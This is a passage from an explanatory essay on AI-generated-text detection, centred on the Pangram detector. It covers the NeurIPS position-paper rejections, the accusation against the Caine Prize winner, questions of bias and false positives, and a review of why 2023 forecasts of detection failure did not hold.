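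Second-language exams also leave out many people who feel targeted. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, Olang' (2025) describes being asked to rewrite a proposal with "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. Olang' learned a formal English with balanced sentences and many transitional phrases, and notes that chatbots tend to use both. A test on learners' essays could miss this problem, which is different from having a small vocabulary.

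Some regional differences may remain. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI at work and in education, wrote that Pangram sometimes flags writing from South Asia and elsewhere as partly AI-generated, but almost never gives it a very high score (Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Thrown into Crisis* (2026)). He gave no figures, and some of the flagged writers may have used AI.

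### How NeurIPS rejected 178 papers

In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected 178 of the 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. That was 18.4% of the total. The track required people to write the papers themselves, with AI limited to "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". In a post published by NeurIPS (2026), the chairs explain how they used Pangram 3.3.2 to enforce this:

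1. They ran every submission through the detector, which splits a paper into stretches of 250 to 350 words and flags each stretch whose probability of containing AI text is above 0.75. A paper's score is the share of stretches flagged. In 273 submissions, every stretch was flagged.
2. They ran 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT. None scored 50% or more.
3. They switched to stretches of about 100 words, so that a little AI text could not taint a long passage. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.
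4. They had GPT-5.5 edit or write passages based on ten of the 2022 papers, in ways ranging from proofreading to writing from a one-sentence plan. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but not the permitted ones.

The chairs then combined the scores with other information:

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 0.8 or more | Author sent in several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or a co-author had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
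| 0.5 or more | Authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

Random errors alone can't explain a score of 0.9. A 6,000-word paper has about 60 short stretches, and at least 54 of them would have to be flagged. If each human-written stretch independently had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, that would essentially never happen. But the stretches share an author, so a style that Pangram consistently misclassifies could still produce a high score. The 2022 papers make it unlikely that this is common, though 159 papers can't rule out a rate of nearly 2%. Pangram may also have trained on some of those papers, which had been online for years, and that would make them a weaker test.

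The further conditions are harder to defend. Rejecting a paper partly because a co-author's other paper was rejected treats the two scores as separate evidence, when the detector could have misread the same style in both. The third condition is hardest on honest authors who used no AI. They have to declare that, and then face a threshold of 0.5, while authors who admit some AI use face one of at least 0.8. The chairs presumably reasoned that a paper written without AI should never reach 0.5, since none of the 2022 papers did.

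Most of the uncertainty was about how the authors had used AI. Pangram's score can't distinguish whether a model rewrote a person's finished argument or invented the argument itself. The chairs tested each kind of use on only ten passages. In the Notre Dame study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram 3.2 flagged most abstracts that a model had rewritten "to sound better". The chairs conceded that responsible and irresponsible authors are often impossible to tell apart, but argued that reviewers should not bear the burden of sorting them out. For the 123 papers with a right of appeal, the authors had to supply a version history showing that the ideas existed before the AI edits and that people had checked the text afterwards.

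One rejected researcher responded by running Pangram on the chairs' own papers, which scored between 24% and 69% AI-generated, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. The researcher said these scores did not necessarily mean that AI had written the papers. If the settings matched the conference's, none of the papers would have reached 0.8, but the highest-scoring one would have been rejected if its authors had declared no AI use.

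ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, chose a more cautious rule. Its organisers review each flagged paper and use detection tools "only as a triage signal rather than standalone evidence", according to r02b's summary of the policy in *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*.

### The accusation against the Caine Prize winner

NeurIPS was enforcing a rule about wording, but when The Atlantic suggested in October 2026 that AI had written a prize-winning short story, the question was whether the named author had written it at all.

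The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing for "The Blue Fighter" when Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that its narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot" and that Pangram flagged almost the entire story. According to the Associated Press article *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026), the only part Pangram didn't flag was an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza said that the story was entirely his own work and drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic crisis. He responded to the suggestion that it differed from his earlier writing by saying that writers change styles and improve over the years.

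The Caine Prize spent a month investigating. According to a statement on its *Press* page, it interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and had an independent forensic investigator analyse the metadata of his drafts. The investigation found four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. On November 11 the prize announced that it had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. It also said that detection tools alone are not a reliable way to decide who wrote a text. From 2027 it will require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers, and it will publish a procedure for handling future concerns.

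The Atlantic defended its article by telling NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners 100% human. This is evidence that Pangram does not routinely flag prize-winning African fiction. But 25 stories can't rule out a false positive rate of 11%, and the older stories had been public longer, so they were more likely to be in Pangram's training data.

Drafts can be combined with a detector score in the same way that a base rate is combined with error rates. In an invented example, 80% of honest writers can produce convincing drafts, and 5% of people who used AI can fake them. Convincing drafts would then divide the odds of AI use by 16. The next table starts from a base rate of 20% and a detector that catches 98% of AI texts.

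| False positive rate for this kind of writer | Chance of AI after a flag | Chance after a flag and convincing drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.96% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 96% | 60% |
| 10% | 71% | 13% |

Readers who believe the first row will think hardly any drafts could clear a flagged writer, while those who believe the last will find good drafts conclusive. None of the tests described so far measured the rate for new fiction by Zimbabwean writers, so nobody can say which row applies to Kundizeza. The investigators had evidence that Pangram's software did not, because they had seen the drafts and interviewed the people involved. The published summary doesn't include the drafts, so readers can't repeat the analysis.

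### The charge of racism

Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR, "I'm not afraid to come out and say it is racism." NPR notes that the writers at the centre of that year's literary scandals were all nonwhite. They included Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien. The Commonwealth prize's own review cleared Nazir. Orélien denied using AI but lost a place on the longlist for France's Prix Goncourt. Emily Bender sees a continuing demand that Black authors prove their credibility "to impossible standards".

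The charge covers both biased software and biased decisions about whom to check. Even a detector with equal error rates does more harm to one group if people check that group more often. Suppose its false positive rate is 0.1% for everyone, and suspicious readers check 5,000 honest stories by Black authors but only 500 by white authors. On average, they will falsely accuse five Black authors and fewer than one white author. Checking every shortlisted story for every prize would correct this, but measuring the software more accurately would not.

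The most relevant evidence about the software itself is the blogger Cremieux's test of the Pan-African Review. Timi Olagunju had argued in the magazine that detectors are biased against African writers because their education encourages careful, grammatical English. If that were so, Pangram should also flag the magazine's older articles. Whitcomb reports that it flagged none of the 150 pre-2024 articles Cremieux tested, but that the share flagged rose in 2024 and climbed steeply in 2025 and 2026. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Cremieux that the company had not trained on the magazine.

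A style that writers learned at school decades ago can't explain a rise that began in 2024. The most likely reason is growing use of chatbots, although some writers may also have picked up chatbots' habits. The test covers only one magazine's articles and no fiction, but it is evidence that Pangram doesn't have a large bias against African writers. It doesn't show whether editors and journalists are quicker to suspect African writers of using AI.

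### Writers who say a detector was wrong

False accusations are certain if enough people use a detector. At the 0.0041% rate that Pangram advertises, a million human texts would produce about 41 false flags. One confirmed false flag therefore doesn't refute the company's figure, and a long list of them can't establish the true rate unless someone also counts the texts that passed. A case can show how a detector fails if the text, the detector and its version are known.

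Many reports lack those details. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that a prospective client had rejected a writing sample because several detectors flagged it, but the client said the reasons were experience and fit. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) doesn't name the detectors, so nobody can repeat the check. Shane's case is better documented, but it dates from 2022 and 2023. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors based on predictability can misclassify published text, but this would not explain an error by a trained classifier like Pangram.

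Other reports prove unreliable when someone checks them. Whitcomb describes a researcher who said that Pangram scored papers from 2016 and earlier as 100% AI. Another user found the abstract, and Pangram did flag it, but Whitcomb says it did not predate AI. In another dispute, Spero accused a critic of altering the image of a Pangram result.

DeBoer's is the strongest individual case because other people can examine it. An accuser reported that Pangram had flagged one section of deBoer's essay. DeBoer got the same result, then published links to the contradictory reports on the section and the whole essay. This happened in July 2026, the month Pangram 4 came out, so the error may have come from either version. Only deBoer knows for certain that no AI was involved, but the two reports contradict each other regardless.

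Brinsa (2026) reports in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* that Pangram scored 44% of *Moby-Dick* as AI-written, although Herman Melville published the novel in 1851. The book was too long for one scan, so Brinsa's team divided it into blocks and added up the results. Brinsa warns that the figure depends on how they chose the blocks and is not a score Pangram gave the whole book. The article appeared on September 1, 2026, after the release of Pangram 4, but the team may have used an earlier version.

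*AI-detectie is niet waterdicht, toch bloeit de sector*, a Dutch-language article, gives a different origin for the same percentage. It reports that the British professor Sam Illingworth got 44% by testing only the novel's first pages with a tool it calls Research. Two different procedures are unlikely to have given the same number by chance, so one account may be a garbled version of the other.

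The figure is also hard to reconcile with the Chicago audit, in which an earlier version of Pangram flagged none of 1,000 passages from novels published before 2000. *Moby-Dick* may be an exception, a newer version may have become worse on old fiction, or something may have gone wrong in the scans. The novel is out of copyright, so anyone could settle this by publishing the exact blocks of text, the Pangram version and every score. Brinsa also reports writing a new passage, using only Grammarly to fix typos and punctuation, that Pangram scored as 100% AI. That may be a false positive, and it matters more than the *Moby-Dick* result because a living writer could be accused of using AI.

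People who have searched systematically for errors have found very few. Ruby hoped to win a bounty that Pangram's chief executive had offered, and picked 1,226 LessWrong passages from before 2020, by 658 authors, that seemed likely to fool the detector. Pangram flagged none of them, even as AI-assisted. If its false positive rate on such passages were above about 0.25%, it would very probably have flagged at least one.

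Pangram could have memorised those posts, and commenters raised the same possibility about VeryFinePrint's test of old web stories. Whitcomb's own check avoids this problem by using unpublished work, two novels written years before ChatGPT and some blog posts, about 80,000 words in all. Pangram flagged none of it. The test is fair but covers only one writer, and Pangram's errors may be concentrated in a few writers' work.

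### What universities did

Universities ran into the base-rate problem as soon as detectors arrived. Turnitin launched its detector in 2023 with a claimed false positive rate below 1%. Faitel reports in *More Human Than Human* that after ten weeks and 38.5 million papers, Turnitin acknowledged a false positive rate of about 4% for individual sentences, with the errors concentrated in introductions and conclusions. Vanderbilt University calculated that even a 1% rate could mean 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers its students submitted each year, and it switched the detector off.

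The same calculation with Pangram's advertised rate gives about three false accusations. A university that rejected detection in 2023 because that number was too high would have reason to reconsider if it trusted Pangram's rate. By 2026, however, universities had a second reason for caution, because at some, such as Tulane, permission to use AI could depend on the course or assignment.

The Dutch-language article reports that professors run theses through detectors and that suspensions based on a detector's result are becoming more common. So even if a university's policy is to judge AI use by whether it was permitted, individual teachers can still treat a detector's flag as enough to decide the case.

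### Whether to treat a flag as proof

The case for acting on a flag alone is strongest when there are many texts, a large share of them are AI-generated, and a mistake does little harm. A forum can't interview every newcomer, and a writer whose post is rejected can post elsewhere. Institutions also routinely act on imperfect evidence. If a detector's error rate really is one in 24,000, its flag is stronger evidence than a teacher's feeling that an essay doesn't sound like the student. Refusing to use it would protect students who cheat, which is unfair to those who do their own work.

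But a very low average error rate may not hold for a particular writer, length and genre, and the accused person usually can't test whether it does. Nor can they question the reasoning behind a score. An honest writer who kept no drafts can offer little except a denial, which a dishonest writer would offer too. The Pan-African Review, the magazine that Cremieux tested, published an article on this problem. *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial* calls for clear rules, human review and a chance to respond before anyone's reputation suffers. Even a correct flag shows only that a model probably chose much of the wording, so whoever imposes a penalty still has to show that this broke a rule.

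Treating flags as proof also changes how honest people write. McGraw has given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas to seem more human. Alex Kirshner, a journalist quoted in The Week's *Pangram* (2026), runs every article through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences to avoid being flagged.

The case against relying on a flag alone is stronger when the penalty is serious. A flag is a good reason to ask for drafts, compare earlier work or have the student explain the essay, since those checks can reveal what a detector can't. A second detector is a poor substitute because two classifiers trained on similar material may misclassify the same style. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, distinguishes between rejecting a text and publicly blaming its author. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR. A wrongly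 rejected writer still loses the sale, but can send the story to another magazine.

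## What the failed forecast shows about detection research

Most of the research behind the 2023 forecast was accurate about what it measured. The forecast failed because people, including some of the researchers, applied those results to models, detectors, readers and texts that the studies did not cover.

### A theorem and a trend

Under the Maryland theorem, detection fails if machine text comes statistically close to human text. Using the theorem as a prediction required separate evidence that the two were converging, and some existed. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pagnoni and colleagues, in which detection accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the model's size grew by the same factor. That trend was reasonable to take seriously, but it came from models older than ChatGPT, and nobody knew whether it would hold for post-trained assistants.

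A much larger test soon gave a reason to doubt it. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, ran 12 detectors on text from 11 models, including the base and chat versions of the open model Mistral 7B. All 12 caught more of the chat version's text. GPTZero caught 96% of it, compared with 29% of the base version's. GPTZero had probably trained on chatbot text, but that can't fully explain the gap. A free classifier that OpenAI had trained only on GPT-2, which is a base model, caught 66% of the chat version's text and 46% of the base version's.

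### Fourteen tools from spring 2023

The failure of early detectors persuaded many people that no detector could work. One widely cited source for this view is Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*. Nine contributors each supplied six documents:

- an English text they had written themselves
- a text they had written in another language and put through translation software
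- two texts by ChatGPT
- a ChatGPT text they had edited by hand
- a ChatGPT text they had run through the paraphrasing tool QuillBot

The researchers ran all 54 documents through 14 detectors between March and May 2023. Every detector confidently gave the right answer for fewer than 80% of the documents, and they concluded that the tools were "neither accurate nor reliable".

That was a fair verdict on several of the products. Content at Scale labelled every document human, and GPTZero wrongly flagged three of the nine human-written English texts. OpenAI's old GPT-2 classifier came third, so most of the new products did worse than a tool built for an obsolete model. Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* attributes the early failures to overreliance on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram has an interest in distancing itself from those tools, but its explanation fits the known weakness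 of perplexity tests on predictable human prose.

None of this could show how well a better detector would work. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* points out that Pangram was not among the 14 detectors Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested. The researchers were advising universities, which could use only existing products, and they limited their main recommendation to "the systems we tested". Their evidence did not support their further claim that an easy solution "maybe even could not" exist.

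### Disguised text in the average

Half of the 36 ChatGPT documents in that test were edited or paraphrased. Separating them from the others gives a different picture of some detectors:

| Detector | All 54 documents | English human text and unedited ChatGPT text | Translated human text | Edited or paraphrased ChatGPT text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 76% | 96% | 100% | 33% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier | 72% | 96% | 78% | 33% |
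| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 54% | 67% | 89% | 17% |
| GPTZero | 54% | 74% | 33% | 33% |

Turnitin classified all 27 documents in the third column correctly, 26 of them with high confidence. Of the 13 documents in the whole test that it did not classify correctly with high confidence, 12 were edited or paraphrased. The sample is tiny, but it does not support the claim that every tool was failing on ordinary ChatGPT essays.

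Weber-Wulff and colleagues had a good reason to include disguised text, since a cheating student may well change a few words. They also reported every category separately. But they assumed, without measuring it, that light editing was the most common kind of misconduct, and readers who remembered only "below 80%" lost the distinction between categories.

RAID has the same problem on a much larger scale. Dugan and colleagues took 14,971 human documents in eight genres, including news and recipes, and had 11 models write counterparts using up to four ways of choosing tokens. They then altered the results in 11 ways, for a total of more than six million texts. The table below shows the share of unaltered AI text that some of the detectors identified when each threshold was set to flag 5% of human texts. The columns for groups of models show averages weighted by the number of texts.

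| Detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Six chat models | Five other models | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 99% | 97% | 92% | 37% | 67% |
| Winston | 100% | 99% | 92% | 47% | 71% |
| Originality.ai | 98% | 90% | 90% | 79% | 85% |
| Binoculars (free) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 68% | 80% |

Nearly half of the texts behind GPTZero's 67% average came from models without chat training, which few students would have used, so the average doesn't show that it missed a third of students' AI essays. Some open models also ran with a repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse words. The penalty lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points, but ChatGPT's website didn't offer this setting.

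The alterations affected each detector differently. Replacing ordinary letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets cut Originality.ai's catch rate from 85% to 9% but left GPTZero's almost unchanged. A detector can counter this by converting the letters back before analyzing the text.

Security researchers normally test against a determined evader, and this is the right test for a rule that students have a reason to break. But it can't show how many people will try to evade detection, or whether software can recognise the text of those who don't. Dugan and colleagues built RAID partly to counter the fatalism that others drew from such results. They argued that the gap they measured between human and machine text was evidence against the idea that better models had made detection unreasonably difficult.

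### Readers with a few months' practice

Fraser and colleagues wrote that the ability of models to produce realistic text "has exceeded our human ability to detect it". Several studies supported this claim. In one, six students familiar with AI text averaged 59% accuracy. In another, teachers of English as a second language recognised AI essays with 61% accuracy, which rose to 67% after a little practice. A third found that annotators with experience of AI text did no better than those without.

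In the same survey, however, people who knew ChatGPT well were much better at picking out its answer when they saw it beside a human one. This was an early sign that practice could help, but it was easy to discount because choosing between two answers is easier than judging one.

The survey covers research up to June 2024, when few people had spent years working with chatbot prose. The readers in those studies had modest experience, and "familiar with AI text" could mean having read a few dozen examples. The mistake was to treat these readers' results as a limit on human ability. In 2025, Russell and colleagues published much better results from people who often used models for writing.

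### Average accuracy and false accusations

A detector can score well on average and still wrongly flag too many human texts to be usable in a school. At a threshold of 0.5, Dugan and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 23% of human texts, and a free classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers flagged 16%. The rates were 0.25% for Originality.ai and 0.00% for both GPTZero and Binoculars. Someone who tried only one of the first two could wrongly conclude that all AI detectors often accuse innocent people.

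RAID set a false positive rate of 5% in advance, which makes the comparison fairer, but that rate is lenient. At a university that receives 75,000 honest papers a year, it would mean 3,750 false accusations. The Chicago audit's cap of 0.5% is ten times as strict. Dugan and colleagues reported that many of the detectors they tested were "nearly inoperable" at low false positive rates, a weakness that an average over all thresholds would have hidden.

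Researchers often had too few human texts to measure false positive rates precisely. A detector that wrongly flagged none of Weber-Wulff and colleagues' nine English texts could still have had a false positive rate of 28%. The uncertainty is large even with hundreds of texts. Wheeler (2026), in *Pangram is good*, found one false positive in 800 texts, while Pangram claimed a rate of one in 10,000 at the time. If that rate were correct, a sample of 800 would still contain at least one false positive about 8% of the time.

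The false positive rate also depends on the texts and on how researchers run the software. OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier wrongly flagged none of the nine English texts in 2023. Two sizes of the classifier flagged 3% and 7% of human texts in RAID, but it flagged 95% in the Chicago audit. The texts alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the researchers may have set up the classifier differently.

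### What has changed since

The best commercial detectors now get much better results on the same kinds of test. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID and, because RAID's models were out of date, on new text from three recent models. Neither detector made a mistake. The companies could have trained their detectors on the human texts, but not on the new AI text.

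At least one critic has publicly changed position. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth originally argued that detectors were useful only for estimating how much AI text large collections contain. In April 2026, after consulting independent computer scientists, Requarth added a correction that began "I got this partly wrong" and accepted that Pangram was accurate on fully AI-generated text, even short passages. Requarth still thinks detectors fail in some real situations.

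### Why companies built the strongest detectors

Anand and colleagues compared seven detectors in 2026. Pangram had the best overall score (0.982), followed by GPTZero (0.909). The best free tool, ImBD, tied with the commercial Originality.ai at 0.897, and the other free tools scored lower.

The companies have an advantage partly because they have more text. Most of the academic datasets that Fraser and colleagues list contain 50,000 texts or fewer, while Pangram's developers could run their detector on about 28 million human texts to find its rare mistakes. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of human texts makes 500 mistakes on 25,000 of them, but more than half a million on 28 million.

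Retraining matters at least as much. The larger version of OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier caught 96% of GPT-2's text in RAID but only 34% of GPT-4's. A company with subscribers has to keep retraining its detector as new chatbots come out, whereas a university group can publish one and move on to another project. Keeping the software private probably also helps, because a humanizer's developers can't download it and test their tool against it without limit.

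Academics can build detectors as good as commercial ones when they have suitable data. The classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on research papers caught more AI prose in such papers than Pangram did. General-purpose chatbots have also caught up. In a test by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none. At list prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. The best open models were clearly less accurate, so companies still own the strongest detectors, though not all of those companies specialize in detection.

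### What closed detectors cost

Jabarian and Imas warn that detector companies' accuracy claims are hard to verify because the companies keep their data and methods private. In *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, a Chicago Booth Review interview about the audit, the researcher says of these products, "You don't know how they built it." An outsider can measure a detector's errors on new texts but can't check whether the company trained it on an old test set. Researchers also can't repeat an experiment once the company has replaced the version they tested.

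In 2023, Weber-Wulff and colleagues also noted that an accused student may find an AI detector's result harder to dispute than a plagiarism match, because plagiarism software shows the matching source while a detector may give only a percentage.

Chatbots can give reasons for their verdicts and quote passages as evidence, but those reasons may not have determined the verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human must have written a text because it contained a date from before modern chatbots. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, hardly any verdicts changed. A student could therefore refute the stated reason and still get the same verdict.

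People have financial reasons to overstate or understate how well detection works. Goedecke calls AI detection a "billion-dollar sub-industry", and Indicator reports that Pangram raised $10 million in early funding. Pangram has advertised 99.98% accuracy, the same figure Winston was claiming when RAID measured Winston's average catch rate at 71%. Humanizer companies profit when students fear detectors and believe a humanizer can beat them. In 2023 the writing company Writer offered a detector that advised users to edit their text until it contained "less detectable AI content". Chatbot companies could lose users if detection were reliable, since some ChatGPT users told OpenAI they would use it less if its text carried a watermark.

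Independent researchers have fewer such interests, and Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts. But some academic work now involves the companies. Desai and colleagues' study has an author who works at Pangram Labs, although its main finding, that cheaper general-purpose models match Pangram, does little to help the company.

### The case that the forecast was early

Some researchers think the forecast may still come true. In a 2025 survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Fraser and colleagues write that models' output has become "harder and harder to detect" and see no reason for that to stop. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, from the same year, argues that most tests cover only the text that models produce from common, direct prompts, which is a small part of what they can write. A detector's result therefore holds only under particular assumptions about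 the model, the prompt and any later editing, and real users often break those assumptions. The paper concludes that a detector's score should be treated as a reference and never as decisive.

Later evidence supports much of this. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) logged every edit and every request to a model as 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, mostly with the model's help. The researchers therefore knew where each word had come from. They labelled the same texts under different definitions of AI-generated text. One definition applies to the whole document, another to each sentence, and another only to sentences whose prompts broke a policy. Detectors often did well under some definitions and poorly under others.

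The 2025 paper's own experiment is much weaker evidence. The paper had five models polish or rewrite the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's 1950 article on machine intelligence, using four prompts, and ran Fast-DetectGPT on the 20 results. In one of two configurations, half of the results scored as less machine-like than Turing's original. The experiment used one famous paragraph, lightly edited human text and a free detector that relied on old models. It shows that this tool can fail on mixed text, but not how a commercial detector handles an essay that a chatbot wrote from scratch.

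Detection could still fail in future. A company might deliberately train a chatbot to write like many different people, or people might pick up more of chatbots' habits. But the 2023 forecast was that detection would fail because general progress would bring machine text closer to human writing. If a company deliberately defeated detection, the forecast failure would have happened for a different reason. Models have improved enormously since 2023, and their ordinary text is still recognisable. The same progress has also produced better detectors. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between general ability and accuracy at identifying who supplied a text's wording and ideas.

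### A test that would have predicted better

A more useful test in 2023 would have had these features:

1. **Separate results for ordinary, disguised and mixed text.** The ordinary text should come from plain requests to the chatbots people actually use. RAID's results for ChatGPT and GPT-4 were much better evidence about students' essays than its overall average.
2. **Base and chat versions of the same models.** This would show whether a trend among base models also holds for assistants.
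3. **A new detector, trained on increasing amounts of data.** If its accuracy is still rising at the end, the failures of existing products say little about what is possible. The researchers should retrain it for each new generation of chatbots.
4. **Human texts that no developer could have collected.** Weber-Wulff and colleagues did this well by writing new texts and never putting them online or even sending them by email. Private archives are another source. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT, most of which detector companies are unlikely to have seen.
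5. **A strict false positive rate, set in advance.** To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 human texts with no false flags. They should come from many writers, including people working in a second language.
6. **Readers chosen for their experience.** People who edit chatbot prose every day should judge the same texts as everyone else, without knowing who wrote them.
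7. **A prediction with a date and a number.** Nobody can score the claim that detection will fail "as models improve". Someone could instead have predicted that by the end of 2025 no detector would catch even half of chatbots' ordinary text at a false positive rate of 0.5%. The Chicago audit, in which Pangram caught more than 99%, would have proved that wrong.
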